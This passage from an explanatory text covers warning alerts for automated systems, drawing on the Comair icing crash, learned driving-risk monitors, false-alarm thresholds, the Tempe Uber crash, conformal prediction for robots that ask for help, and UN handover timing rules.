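The situation developed quickly, according to the flight recorder data in the NTSB report. About 14 seconds before the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was banking 23 degrees to the left, and the autopilot began to turn the control wheel to the right to stop the bank from growing. The bank still grew, and about eight seconds before the loss of control it passed 30 degrees, slightly more than the autopilot would normally command. The captain commented on the low speed about three seconds before the loss of control.

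Once the bank had passed 45 degrees, the autopilot disconnected by itself. Its correction to the right disappeared, and in less than two seconds the aircraft rolled to about 140 degrees, nearly upside down. The stall and disconnection warnings came at about the moment the autopilot disconnected. A "bank angle" warning, set for 50 degrees, came about five seconds later. Everyone on board died.

As on Flight 006, the autopilot had kept the crew from noticing the problem. A pilot flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force needed to hold the turn. The wheel moved visibly, but only slightly until the last eight seconds, and the pilots were dealing with the airspeed.

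The stall warning failed for a different reason. It measured the right quantity, the angle at which the wing met the air, but its limit was too high for a wing with ice on it. A wing stalls (abruptly loses lift) when this angle is too steep. On this aircraft, the warning came at 10 degrees, well below the 18 degrees at which a clean wing stalled. However, wind tunnel tests showed that this type of wing could stall at only 5 or 6 degrees with a thin layer of rough ice and a small ridge on its leading edge. Another aircraft, the ATR 42/72, lowers its warning angle from 12.5 to 7.5 degrees when the crew turns on the anti-icing system, but the crew must still recognise the icing conditions.

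The NTSB mainly blamed the FAA's standards for flight in icing conditions and its failure to require adequate procedures and minimum speeds. Pilots of the same aircraft type had experienced six icing-related upsets before the crash, and a year earlier an FAA engineer had recognised in a draft report that the autopilot could mask the signs of ice.

The NTSB concluded that the pilots "might have been able to avoid" the upset if they had been alerted earlier, when the bank first exceeded the autopilot's normal limit. This happened slightly more than eight seconds before the loss of control. In simulator tests, reducing the wing's angle to the airflow could still prevent the loss of control until the autopilot disconnected, so there was physically enough time. However, a surprised crew might have needed longer to work out what to do.

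A later incident offers some support. The pilots of Westair Flight 7233, also an EMB-120, felt their aircraft shudder in icing conditions and disconnected the autopilot themselves. The aircraft rolled several times and lost 600 feet, but they recovered. They had also switched on the inflatable boots that break ice off the wings, so the autopilot was not the only difference between the two flights.

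### "Bark before bite"

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) replaced autopilot guidance from 1968. The 2014 revision describes an autopilot that holds its correction near the limit for a long time while the crew is unaware of the danger. The revision's remedy, headed "bark before bite", is that the crew should be alerted and have their hands on the controls before the autopilot disengages.

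The circular covers the sustained roll command that would have mattered on Flight 006, as well as a sustained pitch command, which may mean that the automatic trim has failed. It also covers a bank or pitch angle beyond the autopilot's operating limits. The alert for excessive bank closely matches what the NTSB recommended after the Comair crash. If the autopilot is designed to disconnect when the aircraft is badly out of trim, an alert should come first, with enough margin for the crew to recognise the problem and disconnect the autopilot by hand. The FAA prefers the autopilot to stay engaged in that situation. Manufacturers should also provide an alert when ice begins to affect the autopilot's performance.

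It makes sense to have one alert based on the aircraft's angle and another on autopilot disconnection. In an earlier incident that the NTSB investigated, an airliner rolled to about 95 degrees with its autopilot still engaged, so a warning that depended on disconnection would not have gone off.

The guidance has two weaknesses. It isn't compulsory, whereas the NTSB wanted the FAA to require the bank and pitch warning on both new and existing airliners. It also lets manufacturers choose the thresholds, with the advice not to set them so low that the alerts become a nuisance.

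### How learned monitors work

All the monitors described so far depend on an engineer choosing what to measure, so they don't solve Norman's problem of the anomaly that nobody foresaw. Researchers have since tried to train computers to recognise the warning signs from data. A learned monitor is a separate program that reads data from the driving system, calculates a risk score many times a second, and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

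One approach, anomaly detection, looks for situations unlike those in the training data. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested it on a neural network that maps the lanes around a car. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity on training scenes, compressed it to 128 numbers per scene and fitted a statistical model of which combinations of numbers were common. The monitor used this model to calculate how improbable the network's activity was for each new scene.

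They measured how well this predicted errors of more than half a metre in the drawn lanes. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best anomaly detector scored 0.729, and a monitor they trained directly on examples of the network's errors scored 0.780. One would expect the trained monitor to do better, since how unusual a scene is does not determine how hard it is.

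Another approach is to estimate the system's uncertainty. Engineers might train five networks separately and have each predict where a cyclist will be in two seconds. The uncertainty score is low if the predictions are close together, and high if some put the cyclist on the pavement and others in the car's lane. But networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake, in which case the score is low even though the predictions are wrong.

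The third approach is to train a monitor on past failures, most conveniently the moments when human drivers took over. *TUM develops AI-enabled early warning system for self-driving cars* (James, 2021) describes how researchers at the Technical University of Munich did this with BMW. Test cars recorded camera and sensor data along with their speed, steering angle and other measurements. A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, then learned which patterns tended to come before a takeover. The researchers analysed about 2,500 takeovers on public roads and reported that the system could predict critical situations up to seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy. This early result was promising, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms, and seven seconds was the maximum warning time, not the typical one.

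A driver may also take over out of caution, or for a reason unrelated to how well the car was driving, so not every takeover is an example of failure. A monitor trained on all takeovers may learn to predict when drivers are nervous as well as when a situation is dangerous. *DRARL* (2025), which uses takeovers recorded in Beijing and Guangzhou to improve driving software, tries to filter out such cases before training. To test the filter, the researchers took 2,400 frames of normal driving and treated each as an unnecessary takeover.

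### Recent results

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, avoided the problem of human takeovers by using failures in a simulator, which records exactly when a car crashes, runs a red light or stop sign, or leaves its route. They labelled every moment in the two seconds before a failure as dangerous and trained a monitor to recognise those moments from the driving network's internal activity, without changing the network.

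One monitor scores each element the network represents, such as a nearby vehicle, a section of lane or part of the car's own plan. It then combines the scores, giving extra weight to the high ones. If one element scores 5 and 49 others score 0, the simple average is 0.1, but the combined score is about 1.4. Low scores for dozens of parked cars therefore don't hide a high score for one pedestrian stepping into the road.

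On one of the three driving networks tested, the monitor scored 0.833 on the AUROC measure, compared with 0.715 for a rival method that detects sudden changes in the car's plans. But with the threshold set to allow alerts in no more than 5% of safe moments, the monitor caught 49.7% of failures, about the same as the rival's 50.5%. Its average warning was 0.7 seconds if missed failures count as zero, or about 1.4 seconds for the failures it caught. That could be long enough for the car to brake by itself, but a driver could hardly use it. The test covered only the two seconds before a failure, so it could not have recorded a longer warning than that.

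Advani and colleagues tested a network that plans a car's path and found that a monitor could predict bad plans without looking inside the network. A monitor that used only the car's own motion, its navigation command and the planned path scored 0.924 at predicting which plans would be more than two metres off on average. A monitor with access to the network's internal activity scored 0.868. Adding the internal data to the simpler monitor brought no clear improvement, either on this task or in predicting whether the planned path would come too close to other road users or touch the edge of the road.

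This result casts some doubt on how much Liang and colleagues gained from looking inside the network, since none of the three monitors they compared theirs with was trained on the same failures using only the car's outputs. The result is also useful for regulators, because if a good monitor needs only what the car measures and plans to do, another company could build it without access to the carmaker's software.

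### Dangers the machine does not recognise

The main objection to relying on these reports is that a machine can't report what it doesn't recognise. If the driving software doesn't detect a pedestrian, it can't calculate a time to collision. Learned monitors have the same problem. As James noted, the Munich system could recognise only situations similar to those it had encountered before.

The objection is weaker for alerts about the machine's own limits. An alert for excessive bank would only have had to compare the aircraft's bank angle with the autopilot's normal limit. It would not have needed to detect ice, and it would work equally well for a fuel imbalance or a failed engine. Monitoring the effects of a problem can catch causes that nobody listed in advance, if the effects appear early enough for someone to act.

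The usual way to detect external hazards is with an independent monitor. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulated driving software with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in hazardous states and found that, in the worst case, the chance of an accident was more than 3% after 9,100 hours of driving. Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower may be very difficult for such complex software, so various researchers have proposed adding a separate safety monitor.

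If the driving software fails in one hazardous situation in 10,000, a monitor misses one failure in 100, and their mistakes are independent, only one hazardous situation in a million leads to an unreported failure. But if half the failures happen in strange situations that neither program was trained on, and the monitor misses all of those, the figure rises to about one in 20,000. The monitor tested by Liang and colleagues missed about half of all failures, so on that evidence it would only halve the number of unreported failures. A monitor that uses different sensors and different training data has a better chance of catching what the driving software misses, and it would be worth testing the two together to find out how often both fail at once.

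A human supervisor with raw sensor data can catch some of the dangers that the software misses. A remote operator looking at a camera image may recognise a police officer's hand signal that the software has ignored. The ship code supports this by recommending that the navigation system make its information and analysis accessible. But the supervisor has to be looking at the right moment, and the raw data must show signs of the danger. None of the instruments in front of the Comair pilots measured the ice on the wings.

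When neither the machine nor its monitor can detect a danger, the remaining options are to check for it regularly or to restrict the automation. The NTSB's *Flying in Icing Conditions?* describes a rule that requires pilots of one small aircraft, the Cessna 208B, to disconnect the autopilot every ten minutes in icing conditions to check whether it has been masking a problem. This may catch a slow build-up of ice, but on Comair Flight 3272 the visible signs lasted only about 15 seconds. After that crash, the NTSB recommended that the crews of propeller-driven airliners fly by hand whenever they turn on the anti-ice systems, so that they could feel how the ice was affecting the aircraft.

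## How certain the machine must be before it reports

A designer who sets a monitor's alert threshold must weigh false alarms against misses. The two correct outcomes are a hit, which is an alert about a real danger, and a correct rejection, which is silence when there is no danger.

Engineers usually describe a monitor by its hit rate, the share of dangers that produce an alert, and its false alarm rate, the share of safe checks that produce one. Someone who hears an alert needs a different figure, the share of alerts that are true. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how people use unreliable warnings, Schuler (2024) gives an example with 100 checks, 40 of them dangerous. The monitor detects 32 of the 40 dangers and gives false alarms on 24 of the 60 safe checks. Its hit rate is 80%, but only 32 of its 56 alerts, or 57%, are true.

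### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability of danger, given everything the monitor has measured. C_false is the loss from a false alarm and C_miss the loss from a miss. In the simplest version, correct outcomes cause no loss.

An alert is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Silence is a mistake only if there is danger, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The alert is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

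p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a danger and raising a false alarm are equally harmful, the machine should report when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, it should report once the probability of danger reaches one in a thousand.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the machine does when the score passes the threshold. A needless beep distracts a driver for a moment, while a needless emergency stop on a motorway could cause a crash. A car should therefore need much less certainty to alert its driver than to brake hard.

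How certain a machine must be before it warns also depends on who is harmed by misses and false alarms. In the panel discussion *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems* (Brill, Bliss and colleagues, 2016), the psychologist James Bliss argued that designers think in terms of a legal duty to warn and so produce excessive warnings. His example was the tyre pressure light, which cold weather or a flat sensor battery can set off. A manufacturer may be sued over a miss, but false alarms mostly burden its customers. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore choose a lower threshold for warning than its customers would.

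### Rare dangers

Suppose danger is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and a monitor has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate. Over a million checks it produces:

| | Danger present | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 9,999 |
| Silence | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, about 1%, are true. The monitor is good, but safe checks are so common that the 1% that trigger false alarms far outnumber the dangers. If it checks once a second, the driver hears a false alarm every 100 seconds on average and meets a real danger about every 2 hours and 47 minutes.

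Under the threshold rule, the machine should still send these alerts if a miss is more than about 101 times as bad as a false alarm. Hitting a pedestrian is surely worse than 101 false alarms, so under this rule the machine should send all 10,098 alerts.

That conclusion is wrong if the driver stops responding, because the rule treats every hit as a danger averted. Let r be the probability that the human responds to a true alert in time. The alert now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false + p × (1 − r) × C_miss, and it's worth sending only when:

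p > C_false / (C_false + r × C_miss)

If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm and the driver always responds, the threshold is about 0.1%. If the driver responds to one true alert in ten, it rises to 0.99%. The alerts in the example have an average probability of 0.98%, so on average they are no longer worth sending. (If the driver would sometimes have noticed the danger anyway, r should be only the improvement that the alert brings.)

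The corrected rule is still incomplete, because r isn't fixed. Each false alarm may make the driver less likely to respond to the next alert. A rule that weighs alerts one at a time leaves this out, so the designer has to compare whole policies. Suppose drivers respond to 30% of true alerts from the monitor above, averting about 30 of the 100 dangers. With a higher threshold, the same monitor might catch only 80 dangers but cut its false alarms to 100. Nearly half its alerts would then be true. If drivers responded to 80% of the true ones, they would avert 64 dangers, so the higher threshold would be safer even though the monitor would miss more dangers.

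### Experiments on crying wolf

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students used a warning indicator to help them with a detection task that resembled running a production plant. They partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment. Worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging.

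Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions: compliance, which is acting when an alert comes, and reliance, which is not acting when there is none. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect). Misses should reduce reliance, because people start checking for themselves and neglect their other work.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects are really separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if it left its safe range. Each did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. Two groups had aids that were right 60% of the time, and the experimenters told them which kind of error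 to expect:

| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 |

False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. On a scale where 0 means guessing, students with no aid scored 3.03 at telling failures from normal readings. Those with the miss-prone aid scored 2.61, which was not a statistically significant drop, and those with the aid prone to false alarms scored 2.04. This group reported 93% of the real failures after an alert but also accepted 35% of the false alarms. They had at least 18 seconds to check the gauge, which a driver rarely has.

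False alarms also reduced reliance. When the aid was silent, students whose aid gave false alarms did worse on the joystick task than those with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were checking the gauge. They had no need to check it, because their aid never missed a failure. False alarms may therefore draw attention away from other tasks even between alerts.

Other results suggest that misses can be worse than false alarms. Schuler describes an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe (2007) in which student pilots watched for conflicts with other aircraft. They did better with an aid that produced four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of each. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that people reacted more strongly to misses. When the share of true alerts fell from 90% to 70%, participants followed alerts without checking about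 25% less often. A fall of only 5 percentage points in the share of silences that were correct had a similar effect on their trust in silence. There is no general answer to which error is worse, so a designer would have to test the particular task.

Being able to check an alert seems to matter more. Manzey and colleagues (2014) also simulated a chemical plant and varied the share of true alerts from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check alerts, most either followed nearly all of them or ignored nearly all of them, and they ignored nearly all only when half or fewer were true. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But when their other task became harder, they began to ignore alerts again. A driver watching the road can check an alert at a glance, but someone supervising several vehicles may be too busy to do so (discussed in a later section).

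Schuler's own analysis combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. For each 10-point rise in the share of true alerts, the rate at which people followed alerts without checking rose by about 7 points. When more than roughly 70% of alerts were true, people were more likely to follow an alert than to check it. The 70% figure is uncertain because only three studies measured how often people checked alerts. None of this evidence covers rates near the 1% in the rare-danger example, because experimenters make dangers common to get enough data in an hour or two.

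### When an aid stops helping

Designers often look for a single minimum figure for an aid's reliability, the share of all its judgements that are correct. Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated one from 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse, and fitted a line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), below which an aid was more likely to harm performance than to help.

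Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the FAA, using the size of each effect and not just its significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they got a similar crossing point of 65%, but with a much wider interval, 39% to 72%. Every harmful effect came from two studies by the same research group, and without those two there would have been no crossing point. Rein and colleagues also found no reliable link between the share of true alerts and how much an aid helped.

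The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence, and it is also the wrong measure for rare dangers. The monitor in the rare-danger example is right in 99% of checks, although 99% of its alerts are false. A monitor that never sent an alert would be right in 99.99% of checks. Rein and colleagues met this problem when they assessed software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. The software comfortably passed their 65% mark if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, but fell well short if they counted none. The share of alerts that are true and the time between false alarms are more useful figures for a car or a ship.

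### The Tempe crash

Fear of false alarms shaped the design of a test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. This account follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's self-driving division had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road in front of it, where there was no crossing.

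| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
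| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ended; alert sounded and the car planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software never classified her as one. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside marked crossings, although Uber's operators encountered them routinely.

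Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or an abrupt change in braking. During that second the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. If the hazard was still there after the delay, the car braked hard only if doing so within its limits could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

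Uber had some reason to worry about false braking. Another vehicle had rear-ended one of its test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, though the report doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development.

But this reason applies only to braking. The threshold rule calls for an alert at a lower probability of danger than emergency braking, but Uber's design gave no alert when the delay began. The operator was the main safeguard during that second, but she received no signal that she was. Her alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian.

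An alert 1.2 seconds before the crash would probably not have saved the pedestrian either. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds before the crash until about 1 second before it. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control 3 seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. To give her 3 seconds before the crash, the system would have had to alert her while it still placed the pedestrian outside the car's path. It might be justified in sending an alert that early if it kept reclassifying an object at the edge of the road, but on city streets this rule could produce many false alarms.

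The Volvo's own safety equipment would have done better. Uber had set it to switch off in self-driving mode, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked, assuming its sensors worked ideally. The standard system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Without any response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

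The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency. Two years before the crash, Meyer had said in the panel published by Brill and colleagues that an operator who must watch passively for hundreds of hours and then intervene within seconds is "doomed to fail".

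Uber afterwards removed the delay, let the car brake hard to soften a collision, and kept Volvo's system on. It reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests the delay had been unnecessary. But Uber had also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, and the result may not hold at the higher speed.

### Graded alerts

With a single threshold, a designer has to choose between many false alarms and many misses. A graded alert, or likelihood alert, uses several thresholds to indicate to the supervisor how likely the danger is.

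Suppose the designer divides the 10,098 alerts in the rare-danger example into two grades. If the upper grade contains 70 true alerts and 100 false ones, 41% of its alerts are true and a driver has good reason to respond. The lower grade has the other 29 true alerts among nearly 10,000. These are still hard to use, but the driver can now tell them apart from the more reliable ones. The car might respond to them itself, for example by slowing slightly. Grading the alerts gives the driver information about danger that the car already had but that a single type of alert would leave out.

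The experimental support for graded alerts is thin. Schuler describes a study by Sorkin and colleagues (1988) that compared an ordinary alert with one that had four levels of likelihood. The graded alert helped only when the participants' other task was difficult. The study had just six participants, though they did about 8,000 trials. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) gave people a graded alert for picking out possible enemy submarines on a simulated radar. It changed how readily they reported a submarine and where they looked, but did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a fairly accurate aid gave a yes-or-no judgement with an estimate of its certainty. People used it poorly, combining its judgements with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

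Another approach is to tell people in advance how reliable the alerts are. Schuler reanalysed an experiment in which participants looked for threats in drone images while doing a second task. With the less reliable of two aids, 54% of alerts and 92% of silences were correct. In a group of 20 who knew these two figures, by the second half 14 consistently trusted silence without checking, and 11 consistently checked alerts. Both habits are sensible with such an aid. Only 2 of the 20 who knew just the aid's overall accuracy consistently trusted silence, as did 5 of the 20 who knew its hit rate and correct rejection rate.

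A follow-up with 78 students was less encouraging. Some were told the share of true alerts and correct silences, as percentages or as frequencies, and others were told nothing. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed alerts, although the informed students adjusted slightly faster. People seem to learn an aid's reliability quite well from experience if they get feedback after every trial. A driver who meets a real danger only once every few months can't learn that way, so advance information may help more on the road than in the laboratory.

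### Conformal requests for help

A stated likelihood is useful only if it is accurate, and the confidence scores that learned systems produce often aren't. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases without assuming that the scores are true probabilities. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) used it to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Its framework, KnowNo, is for robots that use a large language model to plan how to follow spoken or written instructions.

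Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The robot's language model lists possible actions and gives each a confidence score. Conformal prediction then keeps the actions that are plausible enough. The robot carries out the action if only one is left, but asks the person which one they meant if there are more.

The threshold comes from calibration data, a set of earlier situations for which people have recorded the right action. With 99 such situations and a target of 90%, the calculation goes as follows:

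1. For each situation, subtract the model's confidence in the right action from 1. A high result means that the model was a long way off.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. In a new situation, keep every action with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to one bowl and 0.35 to the other, both reach the 0.2 threshold and remain options, so the robot asks. If it assigns 0.85 to one of them, no other action can reach 0.2, so the robot goes ahead.

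The method guarantees that the right action will be among those kept at least 90% of the time. If the new situation is drawn in the same way as the 99 earlier ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however poor the model is, but with a poor model the robot will keep many actions and constantly ask for help. The method limits how often the robot is wrong without asking, but it doesn't limit needless questions, so the cry-wolf problem remains. KnowNo is designed to reduce such questions by keeping the sets small.

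The same calculation can set the threshold for a danger alert. An engineer would collect 99 recorded dangers, run the monitor on each and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The monitor would then catch a new danger of the same kind with at least 90% probability. Catching 99.9% would take at least 999 recorded dangers, which are hard to collect on real roads.

The guarantee is also an average over all dangers. If nine dangers in ten are ordinary and the monitor catches 99% of those, it can catch only 9% of the unusual ones and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the calibration data, so a monitor calibrated on summer recordings has no guarantee in snow. In Tempe, recordings from Uber's own test routes would have included people crossing the road away from crosswalks, but a calibration set limited to situations its engineers had planned for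 would not have.

Later robot studies have worked on both weaknesses. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fisac had the language model consult worked examples of reasoning about ambiguous instructions before choosing. This reduced unnecessary questions while keeping a conformal guarantee. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), Michelle Zhao and colleagues let the threshold change while a robot arm was learning from a person. When the person's corrections showed that the robot's predictions had become unreliable, it asked for help more often. This method relaxes the assumption that conditions stay the same, but its guarantee covers the long-run error rate, not the next situation. The robot must also make some mistakes before its threshold adjusts, which is more acceptable for a robot arm than for a car travelling at 45 mph.

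## How early the report must come

The lead time of an alert has to cover everything that happens after the machine recognises a danger. A designer can estimate how much is needed by adding up the steps:

required lead time = transmission + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + physical response of the machine + margin

Transmission takes a fraction of a second inside a car. It can take longer if the supervisor works in a remote operations centre, and their command then has to travel back as well. The four human steps make up the takeover time, and the margin allows for errors in the other figures.

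A car at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres every second, or about 361 metres in ten seconds. Suppose its driver is reading, and a stationary obstacle blocks the lane ahead. With round figures for the human steps, the sum looks like this:

| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 0.1 s | 4 m |
| Noticing the alert | 1 s | 36 m |
| Understanding the situation | 2 s | 72 m |
| Deciding what to do | 1 s | 36 m |
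| Moving hands and feet to the controls | 0.5 s | 18 m |
| Braking to a stop at 5 m/s² | 7.2 s | 130 m |
| Margin, at full speed | 2 s | 72 m |
| Total | 13.8 s | about 370 m |

The alert has to come while the obstacle is about 370 metres away, a time to collision of just over ten seconds. Braking twice as hard would shorten that distance by only 65 metres. If the driver needed 10 seconds for the human steps instead of 4.5, the distance would grow by about 200 metres.

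On a large ship, the vessel's physical response matters more than human reaction time. International manoeuvring standards allow a ship up to 15 times its own length to stop in an emergency, which is 3 kilometres for a ship 200 metres long. A few seconds' delay on the bridge adds little to that distance.

The human steps also overlap. For example, a driver may reach for the wheel before working out what is wrong. Adding up the times for each step therefore slightly overestimates how long most people need, which is safer than underestimating it.

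### Planned events and sudden obstacles

How much warning a car can give depends on how early it can identify the problem. Under Regulation 157, the demand for a planned event, such as the end of a motorway section, must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. The driver normally gets at least ten seconds, and the car then aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 while braking at that limit, so it must issue the demand at least 524 metres before the end of the section. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it needs about 690 metres. A car that has the end of the motorway on its map can issue the demand early enough in either case.

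Suppose a load falls from a lorry and comes to rest 100 metres in front of the car. At 130 km/h the car would reach it in 2.8 seconds. To give the driver ten seconds and still leave room to stop when braking at 5 m/s², the car would have to detect the load from 491 metres away. Improving the alert cannot solve this, because the load was not yet on the road when the car was that far away.

This is why the regulation leaves the car to handle imminent collisions, which it defines as ones that braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid. Stopping within 100 metres would take 6.5 m/s², which is above that threshold. The car must show the driver a visual signal while it brakes or steers, but only to explain what it is doing. If it avoids the collision, it keeps driving and doesn't need to hand over control.

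Many unplanned events fall between these cases. The regulation requires the car to issue a transition demand as soon as it detects such an event, but sets no minimum distance. If a car detects roadworks 250 metres ahead and continues at 130 km/h, it will reach them in 6.9 seconds. However, it may slow down while it waits for the driver. If it slows steadily to 50 km/h, it will take ten seconds to cover the same distance, with braking of only 2.2 m/s². A car can therefore create some of the lead time it needs, as long as its brakes work and the traffic behind has room to react.

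### The ten seconds and their exceptions

The United Nations set out the timing of an ordinary transition demand in Regulation 157 as follows:

| Time since the demand began | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The demand escalates and, if the car is moving, includes a signal the driver can feel |
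| 10 seconds at the earliest | The car may begin to stop itself if the driver has not responded |

The car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins its stop, which a later section describes, but the danger may be less than ten seconds away. While the demand lasts, the car must keep handling whatever happens, including emergencies, and a driver who is slow to respond is safe only because the car does this competently.

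The main exception is that the car may begin to stop at once after a severe failure of the automated system or the vehicle. The regulation's examples of severe vehicle failures include a loss of power, a brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The failure of a single sensor normally doesn't count unless something else is also making the system unsafe. Manufacturers must declare which severe failures will trigger an immediate stop, and even then the system must try to make a safe handover possible. The driver may therefore get the shortest warning when the car is least able to cope without help, which is hard to avoid.

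The regulation allows much longer when the driver becomes unavailable but the car has no fault. The system must treat drivers as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and head movement, each within the last 30 seconds. When it finds a driver unavailable, it gives a distinctive warning, which can last up to 15 seconds before the system must issue a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep just after showing those signs, the car might take 30 seconds to notice, warn for 15 and issue a transition demand for 10. In those 55 seconds it would travel almost 2 kilometres at 130 km/h.

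A manufacturer may make these checks faster, since the system can judge a driver unavailable at any time. But people sit still and look away for good reasons, so a shorter limit would produce more false alarms. The long limit is acceptable while the car doesn't need the driver. If the car detects roadworks just as the driver falls asleep, however, it can't wait for the 45 seconds of checks and must issue its demand to a driver who probably can't respond.

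### The fallback user in the 2026 rules

The UN's 2026 texts on automated driving don't appear to set an equivalent of the ten-second rule for the fallback user. Manufacturers would instead have to justify in their safety case how much time they allow.

The texts focus more on whether the user is ready. One check in the working documents that GlobalAutoRegs summarises is whether the user has looked at the area relevant to driving. Canada, the Netherlands, the UK and the European Transport Safety Council proposed guidance that divides this area into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the system or situation, the user might need to look at one zone or several. The information a user needs to take over must also be present continuously, for instance through ambient lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour.

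Making the handover depend on the driver's readiness is sensible, because ten seconds can be too long for an alert driver and too short for one who was asleep. But it makes approval harder, because users vary in how much time they need, and only a test with enough of them can show whether the manufacturer has allowed enough time.

The draft guidance was unsettled on this point. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to explain what counts as sufficient testing of the fallback response. It also removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. The Commission encouraged manufacturers, in another proposal the same day, to explain their participant numbers with calculations and to test people other than engineers.

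If 30 people take part in a test and all of them take over in time, the manufacturer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 10%. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would need 299 people with no failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that the experts still expected to restructure before a September 2026 meeting. The governments that complained in October about the undefined start of a handover had found a related problem, since nobody can measure how long a user had to take over without knowing when the time began.

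### What the takeover experiments found

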